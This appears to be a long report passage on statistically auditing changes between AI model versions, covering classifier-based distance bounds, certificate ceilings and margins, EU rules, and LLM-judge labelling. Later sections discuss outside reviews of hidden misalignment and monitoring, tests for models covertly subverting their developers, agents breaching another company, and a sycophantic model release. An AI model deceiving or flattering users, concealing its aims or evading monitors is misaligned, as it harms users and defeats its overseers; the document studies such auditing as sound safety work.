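Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Mimic and Classify*, list an equivalent formula as a piece of statistical folklore. Real classifiers are rarely the best possible, so their accuracy gives only a lower limit:

distance ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) contains a short proof of this inequality. Apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 80% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.6, which means that some property is at least 60 percentage points more common in one version's outputs than in the other's.

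The limit holds even though labels leave out most of what an output contains. As Michel and Näf note, summarising data can shrink the distance but never increase it, so a difference in the labels must also exist in the full text. This assumes that the labeller has no other clue to the source, such as a model name. The equal shares also matter, because if the new version had written 90% of the test outputs, a classifier that always predicted "new" would be 90% accurate without detecting any difference between the versions.

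The formula also assumes that the classifier judges one output at a time. The classifier in *VibeCheck* uses comparisons of two answers to the same prompt to predict which model wrote which. When LOT records only whether a feature is present, its labeller also reads two traces side by side. Two answers give more evidence than one, so the same accuracy establishes a smaller minimum distance. For a distance *d*, the best accuracy on pairs is at most 1 − ½(1 − *d*)², so 80% accuracy shows only that the distance is at least about 0.37.

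### How much a small test set can prove

Sampling error can greatly weaken these limits. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) treats the classifier's predictions as tosses of a biased coin, so a confidence interval for the accuracy is easy to calculate. The table uses the exact version of this interval. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time.

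| Correct verdicts | 95% interval for accuracy | Distance proved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 52% to 96% | at least 0.04 |
| 32 of 40 | 64% to 91% | at least 0.29 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | at least 0.42 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% | at least 0.55 |

The first row uses a real result, LOT's 80% on the AIME questions for AceReason and its predecessor. Chen and colleagues report 33 accuracies on AIME for AceReason against five other models. All but one, a 54% for few-shot prompting, match a whole number out of 15, such as 53% (8/15) or 80% (12/15). If they had scored the two traces for each of the 15 test questions separately, about half of the results should have been an odd number out of 30, such as 57% (17/30) or 63% (19/30), but none was. LOT's 80% is therefore 12 out of 15, which supports a distance of 0.04 at best, rather than 0.6.

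A less ambitious question is whether the classifier does better than guessing. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses this approach, which pools and shuffles the two samples, trains a classifier on one part and counts its correct verdicts on the rest. If both samples come from the same source, each verdict is like a fair coin toss. Guessing would get 12 or more out of 15 right only 1.8% of the time, so the two models' AIME traces probably differ. The fixed taxonomy got 10 right, which guessing would match or beat 15% of the time.

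Outputs used to train the classifier cannot also be used to test it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers such tests unsuitable for small data sets for this reason, and says they also lack power because accuracy can only change in steps. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016), however, found that in a simple case with two bell-shaped distributions, the test's power improved with more data about as fast as any test's could, although it may be worse by a constant factor.

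### When accuracy is close to 50%

If the shop knew that the distance was at most 0.01, it could rule out an increase of more than one percentage point in any behaviour, including those nobody had thought to list. A claim that nothing has got worse needs an upper limit of this kind. Source accuracy can't provide one, because a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to how similar the versions are.

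The taxonomy may omit the behaviour that changed, or the labeller may fail to detect it. The classifier may also miss a difference that the labels record. Suppose both versions agree to half of all refund requests, but the old one apologises only when it refuses and the new one only when it agrees. Each version then apologises in half of its replies. A logistic regression with one weight per label would give both labels a weight of about zero and do no better than chance. A classifier that used the two labels together would be right every time, so the distance is 1.

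The result depends heavily on the reader. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to name the source of texts written by 34 models from 11 companies. On the same texts, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 60% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 11%. Even Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. These readers had no examples to learn from, so their task was harder than an auditor's. Still, anyone who relied on DeepSeek's answers alone would badly underestimate how recognisable the texts are.

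Small changes can also add up. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained an add-on for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and applied it at seven strengths. Outputs at most neighbouring strengths were nearly impossible to tell apart, but they became steadily easier to distinguish from the original model's as the strength increased. A company that compares each version only with the previous one could therefore find little difference each time, even as the model moves far from where it started. It should also compare new versions with an older baseline.

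Rare behaviours hardly affect a classifier's accuracy, even with perfect labels. Suppose the new version does something dangerous in one output per thousand, the old version never does it, and nothing else has changed. Among 1,000 outputs from each version, the best classifier assigns the one dangerous output to the new version and everything else to the old. It gets 1,001 out of 2,000 right, or 50.05%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power, an auditor would need about six million test outputs for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. But an auditor who searched 3,000 of the new version's outputs for the dangerous behaviour would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

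The shop's problem is similar but less extreme. When improper refund promises rise from 2% to 4%, even perfect labels let someone guess the version with only 51% accuracy. Distinguishing that accuracy from chance takes about 7,700 outputs per version, while comparing the two rates directly takes about 1,140.

Michel and Näf use artificial data to illustrate the problem. They drew 10,000 points from each of two sources, which were identical except that 1% of the second source's points came from a shifted group. A classifier that picked the more likely source was right 49.9% of the time. With a stricter cutoff, it attributed only 88 points to the second source, 75 of them correctly. Accuracy was still only 50.3%, but a split of 75 to 13 would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.09%). An auditor who gets an accuracy near 50% should therefore check the outputs the classifier is most confident about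 before concluding that the versions don't differ.

### When accuracy is high

High accuracy proves that the two versions differ greatly, but the difference may be harmless. If 95% of the new version's replies open with "Hi there!", a classifier can reach 97.5% accuracy from that greeting alone, whether improper refund promises have doubled, halved or stayed the same.

Language models are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained neural classifiers on the full text of 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On new answers, the five-way classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When only two chatbots were compared, accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%, so the distance for every pair is about 0.94 or more.

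Much of this comes from habits that have little to do with safety. When Sun and colleagues replaced the text with "xxx" and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists, accuracy was still 73.1%. When they shuffled the words of each answer, it was 88.9%, so word choice matters far more than word order. The first token alone gave about 50%. According to the explanations that Desai and colleagues collected, GPT models also tend to use curly quotation marks, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes.

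Length and format explain only part of the difference between models. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models to answer in plain text, accuracy in identifying them fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With a limit of 100 words, it was 93.0%. After another model had summarised the five chatbots' answers, a classifier could still identify the source of 58.1% of them, so the chatbots also differ in what they mention. These results don't show whether any of them gives worse advice.

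Even two training runs with the same recipe can leave a detectable difference. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and data order. The models' benchmark scores were nearly the same, but a neural classifier trained on a million texts from each model identified the source of a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

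Tests that use more than the text are even more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of further training from a model's token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the question as whether a model's weights have changed at all. This suits a customer who wants to know if a provider has swapped the model, but the answer is already known when an update has been announced. Michel and Näf point out more generally that two real samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution, so a good classifier will always find a difference with enough data.

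### Readable labels compared with full text

Readable labels usually identify the source less accurately than a classifier with access to the full text. LOT's 80% to 100% accuracy for very different reasoning models is hard to compare with the chatbot results because the models, prompts and test sets were all different. It is safer to compare methods on the same outputs.

Modarres and colleagues tested how accurately text could be matched to one of eight models from different families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Features that a person could easily check, such as length, headings, punctuation and repetition, gave an accuracy of 52%. Patterns of words and characters gave 80%, and all the evidence together gave 81%. After the researchers removed formatting and punctuation and trimmed the beginnings and ends of the texts, accuracy fell to 26% with the easily checked features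 and 68% with the word and character patterns.

The gap was smaller between related models. For Llama 3.1 70B and its successor Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 60% with readable features and 66% with all the evidence. By the formula for single outputs, the corresponding distances are at least about 0.21 and 0.33, before allowing for sampling error. Two releases in the same family can evidently be much harder to tell apart than two companies' chatbots. The same is true of models that differ only in size, as Sun and colleagues got between 63% and 86% accuracy for such pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

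These readable features describe the surface of a text. A taxonomy with entries such as "promises a refund the policy does not allow" might identify the version more or less accurately, but it may be more useful even if it is less accurate. Even an accurate classifier gives the shop nothing to act on if it recognises the new version by how often the word "overall" appears.

### Where source accuracy helps

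Source accuracy works well as a first check for unannounced changes. One test covers all 18 features, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for 18 comparisons. Harmless variation seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that one Llama model had written with different sampling methods, their accuracy was between 50% and 60%. The auditor should still run a null test with the same classifier.

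The classifier can also help rank features. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at which features it relies on and which outputs it classifies most confidently. In LOT's logistic regression, the weights show which features it relies on, but features that occur together can share or swap weight. If the new version writes longer answers with more headings, either length or headings could end up near the top. Removing one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy has the same weakness, because the remaining feature may make up for the missing one. The ranking also reflects how distinctive a feature is, so the greeting will come above the refund promises, and somebody still has to sort the list by how much harm each behaviour could do.

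Source accuracy can also help an auditor decide when to stop adding features. The auditor could train a neural classifier on the full text of the same outputs and compare its accuracy with the taxonomy's. If the neural classifier reaches 95% and the taxonomy 70%, the labels are missing something common. Repeating the comparison with formatting removed would show whether the missing part is mostly layout. Once the two accuracies are close, searching the same outputs further will probably add little, and the auditor would do better to write prompts that test for rare and serious behaviours. This comparison needs plenty of data, since Sun and colleagues' classifiers kept improving up to about 10,000 answers per model. With a few hundred outputs, a neural classifier may do no better than the taxonomy because it had too little training data.

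## What a certificate for a new version would have to state

The shop wants assurance that its updated assistant is no worse than the old one, but "no worse" and "safer" are both too vague to test. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has explained that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. A certificate should therefore name the behaviours it covers and set a limit for each.

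### Ceilings, margins and new behaviours

The weakest useful claim is a *ceiling*. It states that a listed behaviour occurs in less than a share *c* of the new version's outputs on the prompt set:

new rate < *c*

The auditor can test this without any outputs from the old version. A *margin* claim compares the two versions and states that the behaviour has not increased by as much as *m*:

new rate − old rate < *m*

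Suppose the shop sets a ceiling of 5% for improper refund promises and a margin of 1 percentage point for any increase between versions. The true rates are 2% for the old version and 4% for the new one, so the new version meets the ceiling but exceeds the margin. A rise from 40% to 40.5% would be within the margin, even though both versions would be far above the ceiling. The ceiling also limits how far small increases can add up over several updates, so it makes sense to ask for both.

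The most ambitious claim is that no important new behaviour has appeared. The shop could make this precise by counting a behaviour as important if the shop would have to compensate the customer or correct what they were told, and as new if it has gone from under 0.1% of replies to over 1%. But the claim would still cover countless behaviours that nobody has thought of, so no list of tests could prove it.

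The first of two testable substitutes is to have people read a random sample of replies and mark any that would require compensation or a correction, for whatever reason. If such replies make up less than 1% of all replies, no single behaviour of this kind can exceed 1%. However, this covers only problems that readers can recognise. They would miss an invented delivery date, for example, if they couldn't check the order.

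The other substitute states how the auditor looked for new behaviours, that the search found no important ones, and how often the same search found planted differences. Readers can then judge how much weight to give the result.

| Claim | The shop's version | What an open taxonomy can add |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Fewer than 5% of replies promise a refund the policy does not allow | Further behaviours to list |
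| Margin | The share of such replies has risen by less than 1 percentage point | Further behaviours to list, especially ones that seem to have changed |
| No important new behaviour | No behaviour that requires compensation or a correction has gone from under 0.1% of replies to over 1% | A search that can disprove the claim but can't prove it |

An open taxonomy is more useful for refusing a certificate than for granting one. If the proposer detects that the new version invents delivery dates, and the auditor confirms this on held-out outputs, the claim that nothing important has appeared is false. But the claim may also be false when the proposer detects nothing. A confirmed behaviour can also be added to the list, with its own ceiling and margin at the next update.

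### Why "no significant difference" proves none of these

If "no significant difference" were enough for a certificate, the easiest way to get one would be to test as little as possible. A significance test treats the versions as alike unless the data show otherwise, and a small sample rarely does. The shop's test would usually miss the doubling of improper promises even with 1,000 ordinary messages, and with 100 messages it would miss the change about 93% of the time.

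To issue a certificate, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption, that the behaviour has increased by at least the margin, and must use the data to rule this out. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for the increase and checks whether its upper end is below the margin. A small audit tends to fail this check because its interval is wide. The calculation resembles Kaplan's equivalence bound, except that the auditor sets the margin beforehand and only an increase counts against the new version.

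A statistically significant difference doesn't rule out a certificate. With enough messages, a rise from 2% to 2.1% would be statistically significant but well within a margin of 1 percentage point.

A certificate that covers several behaviours should require the new version to pass a separate test for each one. The auditor then doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's. A version that is over the limit on some behaviour can only be certified if it passes the test for that behaviour, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other behaviours are on the list. But as the list grows, a good version becomes more likely to fail some test by chance.

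### Who sets the limits

Chishti and colleagues propose that the company using a model set its own limits in a "production contract". Their example requires at least a 95% pass rate on complex programming tasks, valid formatting every time and no security violations. A "compatibility gate" compares the results in each category with the limit and triggers a review if any category fails. They admit that they chose thresholds by intuition, and that some answers passed every check in one run and failed in the next.

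An audit can require that a sample contain no violations, but a certificate has to set the ceiling on the true violation rate above zero, because a sample can't prove that the rate is zero. If an auditor finds no violations in 25 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) set out a broader framework for deciding when an AI system is good enough to use. They put a price on some failures, such as a refund issued in error. They set a maximum probability for harms that nobody can reasonably price, and no saving elsewhere can make up for exceeding it. They argue that the company running the system shouldn't choose these limits alone, because looser ones make its product look better. At a minimum, the company should publish the limits with its reasons.

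They also want each limit to hold for every affected group as well as on average. The shop's new version meets a 5% ceiling across all messages, but 40% of the customers who ask about refunds get an improper promise, so the certificate should have a separate ceiling for refund messages.

To compare versions, Abbas and colleagues suggest a simple measure of drift:

*D* = the share of requests on which the two versions choose different types of outcome

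The types of outcome might be answering, declining, passing the request to a person and authorising an action. If *D* is 1%, no type can have become more than 1 percentage point more common. But two answers count as the same outcome even if only one promises a refund. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring the content of answers as well.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

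The closest existing rule to a certificate for a new version is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced of these models. Companies that sign the Code agree to assess large-scale risks, including attacks with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The Code doesn't cover a shop's refund promises, but its rules for comparing models are still instructive.

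The full text is also in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It allows a company to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier *safe reference model* if it meets three conditions for a given risk:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
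3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

A model that qualifies for every risk does not need independent external evaluation. The clause can also cover models released together. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of Claude at once, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. A new flagship model would often fail the second condition, since greater capability is usually the reason for releasing it.

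The third condition has a similar weakness to "no significant difference", because a company that searches less thoroughly will know of fewer differences. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error, but it doesn't say how wide. An open taxonomy could make the condition more demanding, because the company would have to consider every confirmed finding as a known difference.

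A comparison also depends on how safe the earlier model was. Under the Code, a reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

Under the Code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code lists further training, new tools and more computing power per answer as changes that could do this. The company's report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. A certificate for the shop should also state such conditions, for example that it expires when the refund policy changes.

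The Code calls for valid and reproducible evaluations but doesn't set a required classification accuracy. Its examples of good practice include large samples, measuring statistical power, and hiding information that could bias human labellers. It neither approves nor excludes taxonomy audits, but it requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, and a taxonomy audit could reasonably be part of that testing.

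### Rules for planned changes

Under a separate EU AI Act rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, a *substantial modification* triggers a new assessment. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a figure.

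The United States has a similar system for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer proposes the criteria for acceptable performance, and the agency reviews them. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

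This comes close to a margin claim, because the manufacturer has to commit to its tests and limits before seeing the results. But an update can have effects that nobody planned, such as the goblins in ChatGPT. A taxonomy audit could help show that an update has gone beyond its plan, but couldn't show that the update stayed within the plan.

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. An audit can show that a company followed its own safety procedures without certifying any version of a model, so a customer would need to check what the auditor confirmed.

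### What outside auditors could conclude at Anthropic

Recent reviews of Anthropic's models show how much outsiders can establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is very unlikely in its models. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models.

That argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the old and new models. A version audit that found many unexplained changes would weaken it, but one that found few would support it only a little, because a concealed intention may leave no trace in a model's outputs.

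In October 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case, working only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Some examples missing from the public report also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

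This reasoning matters for certificates because it relies on limited capability, and the next version may be more capable. A more capable version could show every listed behaviour as often as the old one and still be more dangerous. A certificate based only on rates of behaviour would miss this, which is a good reason to compare capability scores too, as the EU code does.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two parties can agree about the risk and still disagree about whether a model has reached a stated limit, so the certificate should define how to measure that limit.

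More access didn't let readers see more of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR listed what it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.

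### The assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

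The fourth, Apollo Research, has the assignment most like a certificate. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a team of six who will spend four months testing four claims about *subversion*, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

- **Training did not encourage subversion.** This concerns the training data and rewards, so a comparison of outputs could not settle it.
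- **Strong tests do not bring it out.** This describes a search, and its value depends on how often the tests would catch a model known to be subversive.
- **Models have not attempted it during internal use.** This is a ceiling of zero for the period that the records cover. To check it, Apollo would need complete records and a reliable way to recognise an attempt.
- **The reasoning behind it would be detectable.** This concerns the detector's true positive rate, which Apollo could estimate with planted examples.

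Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics think the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get access like that of employees. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,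 and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

An earlier investigation at OpenAI suggests that automated reading can be unreliable. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A taxonomy audit gives its labeller a much narrower task, and people can check the labels against a written definition. The proposer has a more open task, so it probably shares more of these weaknesses.

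### Whether a taxonomy audit can stand alone

Kempf and colleagues say that the methods they tested have not been stress-tested enough to serve as the only audit of a model's safety, and that people should check any important finding by hand. They also recommend the methods as a practical check before release and for outside testers, since the methods need only the models' outputs. Audits like Pope's are cheap enough to run for every update, which supports this recommendation.

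These two positions are compatible if the audit works like Chishti's gate. A worrying finding would stop the release until somebody had looked into it, and an empty report would allow the other tests to go ahead but would not replace them. A busy company might wrongly treat the empty report as a certificate, as OpenAI did with its good benchmark results when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o.

If the update had left improper refund promises at 2%, the shop's certificate might read as follows, using the invented planting results from earlier:

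- **Versions and prompts:** The auditor compared the March and May versions, with the settings attached, on random samples of April's customer messages.
- **Ceilings:** With 95% confidence, the May version makes improper refund promises in fewer than 5% of all replies and fewer than 30% of replies about refunds.
- **Margin:** With 95% confidence, the share of all replies with such a promise has risen by less than 1 percentage point.
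- **Labelling:** Staff checked a sample of labels from each version. The certificate lists the error rates for both, and the confidence limits allow for them.
- **Search:** An open audit found no other change that staff considered harmful. In trials, it recovered 16 of 20 planted rises from 20% to 40% of refund replies, but only 3 of 20 from 2% to 4% of all replies.
- **Expiry:** The certificate lapses if the shop changes its refund policy or the assistant's settings, or if the provider changes the model.

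## How accurate the labelling must be for a certificate

The shop's labeller labels 95% of all outputs correctly. Only 2% of outputs contain an improper refund promise, so a program that marked every output as harmless would be right 98% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a labeller can support a certificate. That depends on its true and false positive rates, the claim being certified, how common the behaviour is, and how many outputs people label by hand.

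Suppose the update left improper promises at 2%, as in the shop's draft certificate, and the staff who check outputs make no mistakes. The shop's figures were calculated from its rates using standard or published formulas, and no study reports them. The sample sizes for ceilings and margins assume 95% confidence and an 80% chance of getting the certificate if the claim is true.

### Testing a ceiling with an imperfect labeller

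In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues work out how to certify that a failure rate is below a ceiling *c* when a language model does most of the labelling. The auditor needs two random samples of outputs. People and the labeller both label the small one, and only the labeller labels the large one. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the labeller's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) from the small sample.
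2. Calculate what share of outputs the labeller would mark if the true rate were exactly at the ceiling. This adjusted ceiling is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *c*.
3. Subtract an allowance for chance, 1.645 × √(*A* + *B* + *C*), to get the threshold.
4. Issue the certificate only if the labeller marks a smaller share of the large sample than the threshold.

The three terms in the allowance cover different sources of error:

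- *A* = adjusted ceiling × (1 − adjusted ceiling) / number of outputs in the large sample
- *B* = *c*² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of human-labelled outputs with the feature
- *C* = (1 − *c*)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / number of human-labelled outputs without it

*B* and *C* allow for uncertainty in the auditor's estimates of the labeller's error rates. Both *B* and *C* are large when there are few human labels, which makes the certificate harder to get.

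Suppose people label a sample of 400 of the new version's outputs, and the counts are the same as for the old version. The sample contains eight improper promises, of which the labeller marks seven, and the labeller also produces 20 false positives. For a ceiling of 5%, the adjusted ceiling is 9.2% and the allowance is 2.0 points, so the threshold is 7.2%. The labeller marks 6.6% of another 10,000 outputs, which is below the threshold, so the shop gets its certificate.

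The case for a certificate would have been stronger without the labeller. The eight promises in 400 outputs give a rate of 2%, which is 2.8 standard errors below the ceiling, while the labeller's 6.6% is only 2.1 standard errors below the adjusted ceiling. Labelling more outputs would hardly help, because *A* accounts for only 5% of the uncertainty. Almost three quarters comes from *C*, the uncertainty about the false positive rate.

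Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing the labeller's error rates the *oracle gap*. If the shop knew these rates exactly, it could test the 5% ceiling with about 800 machine-labelled outputs and no human labels. Because it has to estimate them, it needs about 640 human labels even with unlimited machine labels. If it used only human labels, it would need about 250.

### When a labeller beats people alone

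Feng and colleagues give a condition for when the test with a labeller is more likely to certify a good model than a test with the same human labels alone. For a true rate *r*, it is

(TPR − FPR)² > [*c*² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / *r* + (1 − *c*)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / (1 − *r*)] / [*r* × (1 − *r*)]

| Ceiling | True rate | TPR | FPR | Left side | Right side | Labeller helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
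| 25% | 15% | 90% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 5% | 2% | 90% | 5% | 0.72 | 2.81 | No |
| 5% | 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.81 | Almost |
| 5% | 2% | 85% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.81 | No |
| 30% of refund replies | 20% | 85% | 5% | 0.64 | 0.54 | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same labeller. Its overall accuracy is 94% in the first row, where it helps, and 95% in the second, where it weakens the test. To help with the 5% ceiling, it would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.5%. The shop's labeller has a true positive rate of 85%, so by this condition it would fail at that ceiling even with no false positives.

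The labeller fails because the behaviour is rare. So although a safer model is easier to certify, a labeller has to be more accurate to be worth using on it.

The condition assumes very large human-labelled samples, so it is somewhat too strict at realistic sample sizes. If the target is an 80% chance of success, a labeller with a 90% true positive rate breaks even at a false positive rate of about 1.9%. The labeller with an 85% true positive rate and no false positives would need only about 150 human labels instead of 250. But 150 outputs would contain about three improper promises, far too few to establish that the labeller catches 85% of them. The shop's actual labeller, with its 5% false positive rate, fails by either calculation.

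The last row of the table looks more promising. On refund replies, where improper promises are common, the shop's labeller would reduce the human labels needed from about 120 to 85. This only holds if the labeller is as accurate on refund replies as on others. If all its false positives are in refund replies, it is useless for this test.

### Experiments and a false certificate

Feng and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, with a ceiling of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. In 1,000 trials per setting, the test kept false certificates below 5%, even with a very poor labeller. When the labeller had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, the test missed far fewer good models than a test using only human labels. This advantage was gone when the false positive rate was 50%.

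The pattern was much the same on real data, where only labellers with high true positive rates and low false positive rates saved human effort. Two small models classified online comments as toxic or hateful, larger models judged whether each classification was right, and existing human labels served as the ground truth. A third data set contained answers by Alpaca 7B that people had labelled as safe or unsafe.

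In one example, a small Qwen model misclassified 41% of tweets, so it should have failed a test with an error ceiling of 30%. The human-labelled sample contained only 25 tweets. The labeller caught all eight of the classifier's mistakes in that sample, but also marked nine of the 17 correct classifications as mistakes, which gave an estimated false positive rate of 53%. At those rates, the labeller should have marked about 67% of all classifications as mistakes if the classifier had been exactly at the ceiling. The labeller marked only 45%, so the test certified the classifier.

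The labeller's false positive rate was much lower than the sample had suggested. If the labeller caught every mistake, its false positive rate was about 6%, given that it marked 45% overall. Overestimating a labeller's false positives makes a certificate easier to get, even though assuming the worst about a labeller may seem cautious. With the 25 human labels alone, which put the error rate at 32%, the classifier would have failed.

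The 5% limit on false certificates is approximate. The proof adds an error term that shrinks as the square root of the number of human-labelled cases grows, including those that have the behaviour. With only eight cases that have the behaviour, this term could matter a great deal. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact calculations instead. They also warn against choosing a labeller on the same human labels that later measure its error rates, because the chosen labeller will look better than it is.

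Prior knowledge can narrow the oracle gap. For example, if an auditor is sure that the true positive rate is above 80%, the calculation can exclude lower values. This helped most with fewer than 50 human labels, but a wrong assumption can lead to false certificates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds a labeller's error rates into the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of output. That would suit the shop, whose labeller may make more errors on refund messages than on questions about parcels.

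### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach does without the error rates. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), the family of methods that includes PPI++, uses the labeller only to correct for an unrepresentative human-labelled sample:

estimate = human rate + λ × (labeller's rate in the large sample − labeller's rate in the human-labelled sample)

In the original method, λ is 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the labeller is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

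People found promises in 2% of the shop's 400 human-labelled outputs, while the labeller marked 6.75%. The labeller marked 6.6% of the large sample, so the 400 probably contained slightly more suspicious-looking outputs than usual. With the shop's error rates, λ is about 0.25, and the estimate falls from 2% to 1.96%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. With 400 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, the shop would get these standard errors:

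| Method | Standard error of the 2% rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.70 points |
| Correction by the labeller's error rates | 1.42 points |
| PPI | 1.14 points |
| PPI++ | 0.63 points |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone, and it reduces the number of human labels needed by only a fifth. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than correcting for the labeller's error rates, unless the labeller is perfect, and that no method can be more precise than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels in large samples. The proofs assume that the human-labelled sample is random and that no information is available beyond the labels.

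The methods were also tested on real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, predicting whether people preferred Claude Opus 4 or a competitor, and people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons served as the human labels. The judges were weak, with true positive rates of 64% to 82% and false positive rates of 26% to 56%. In three of the six tests, 90% confidence intervals based on the judges' uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for intervals corrected using the judges' error rates.

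A standard interval based on the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak seem to have added no precision.

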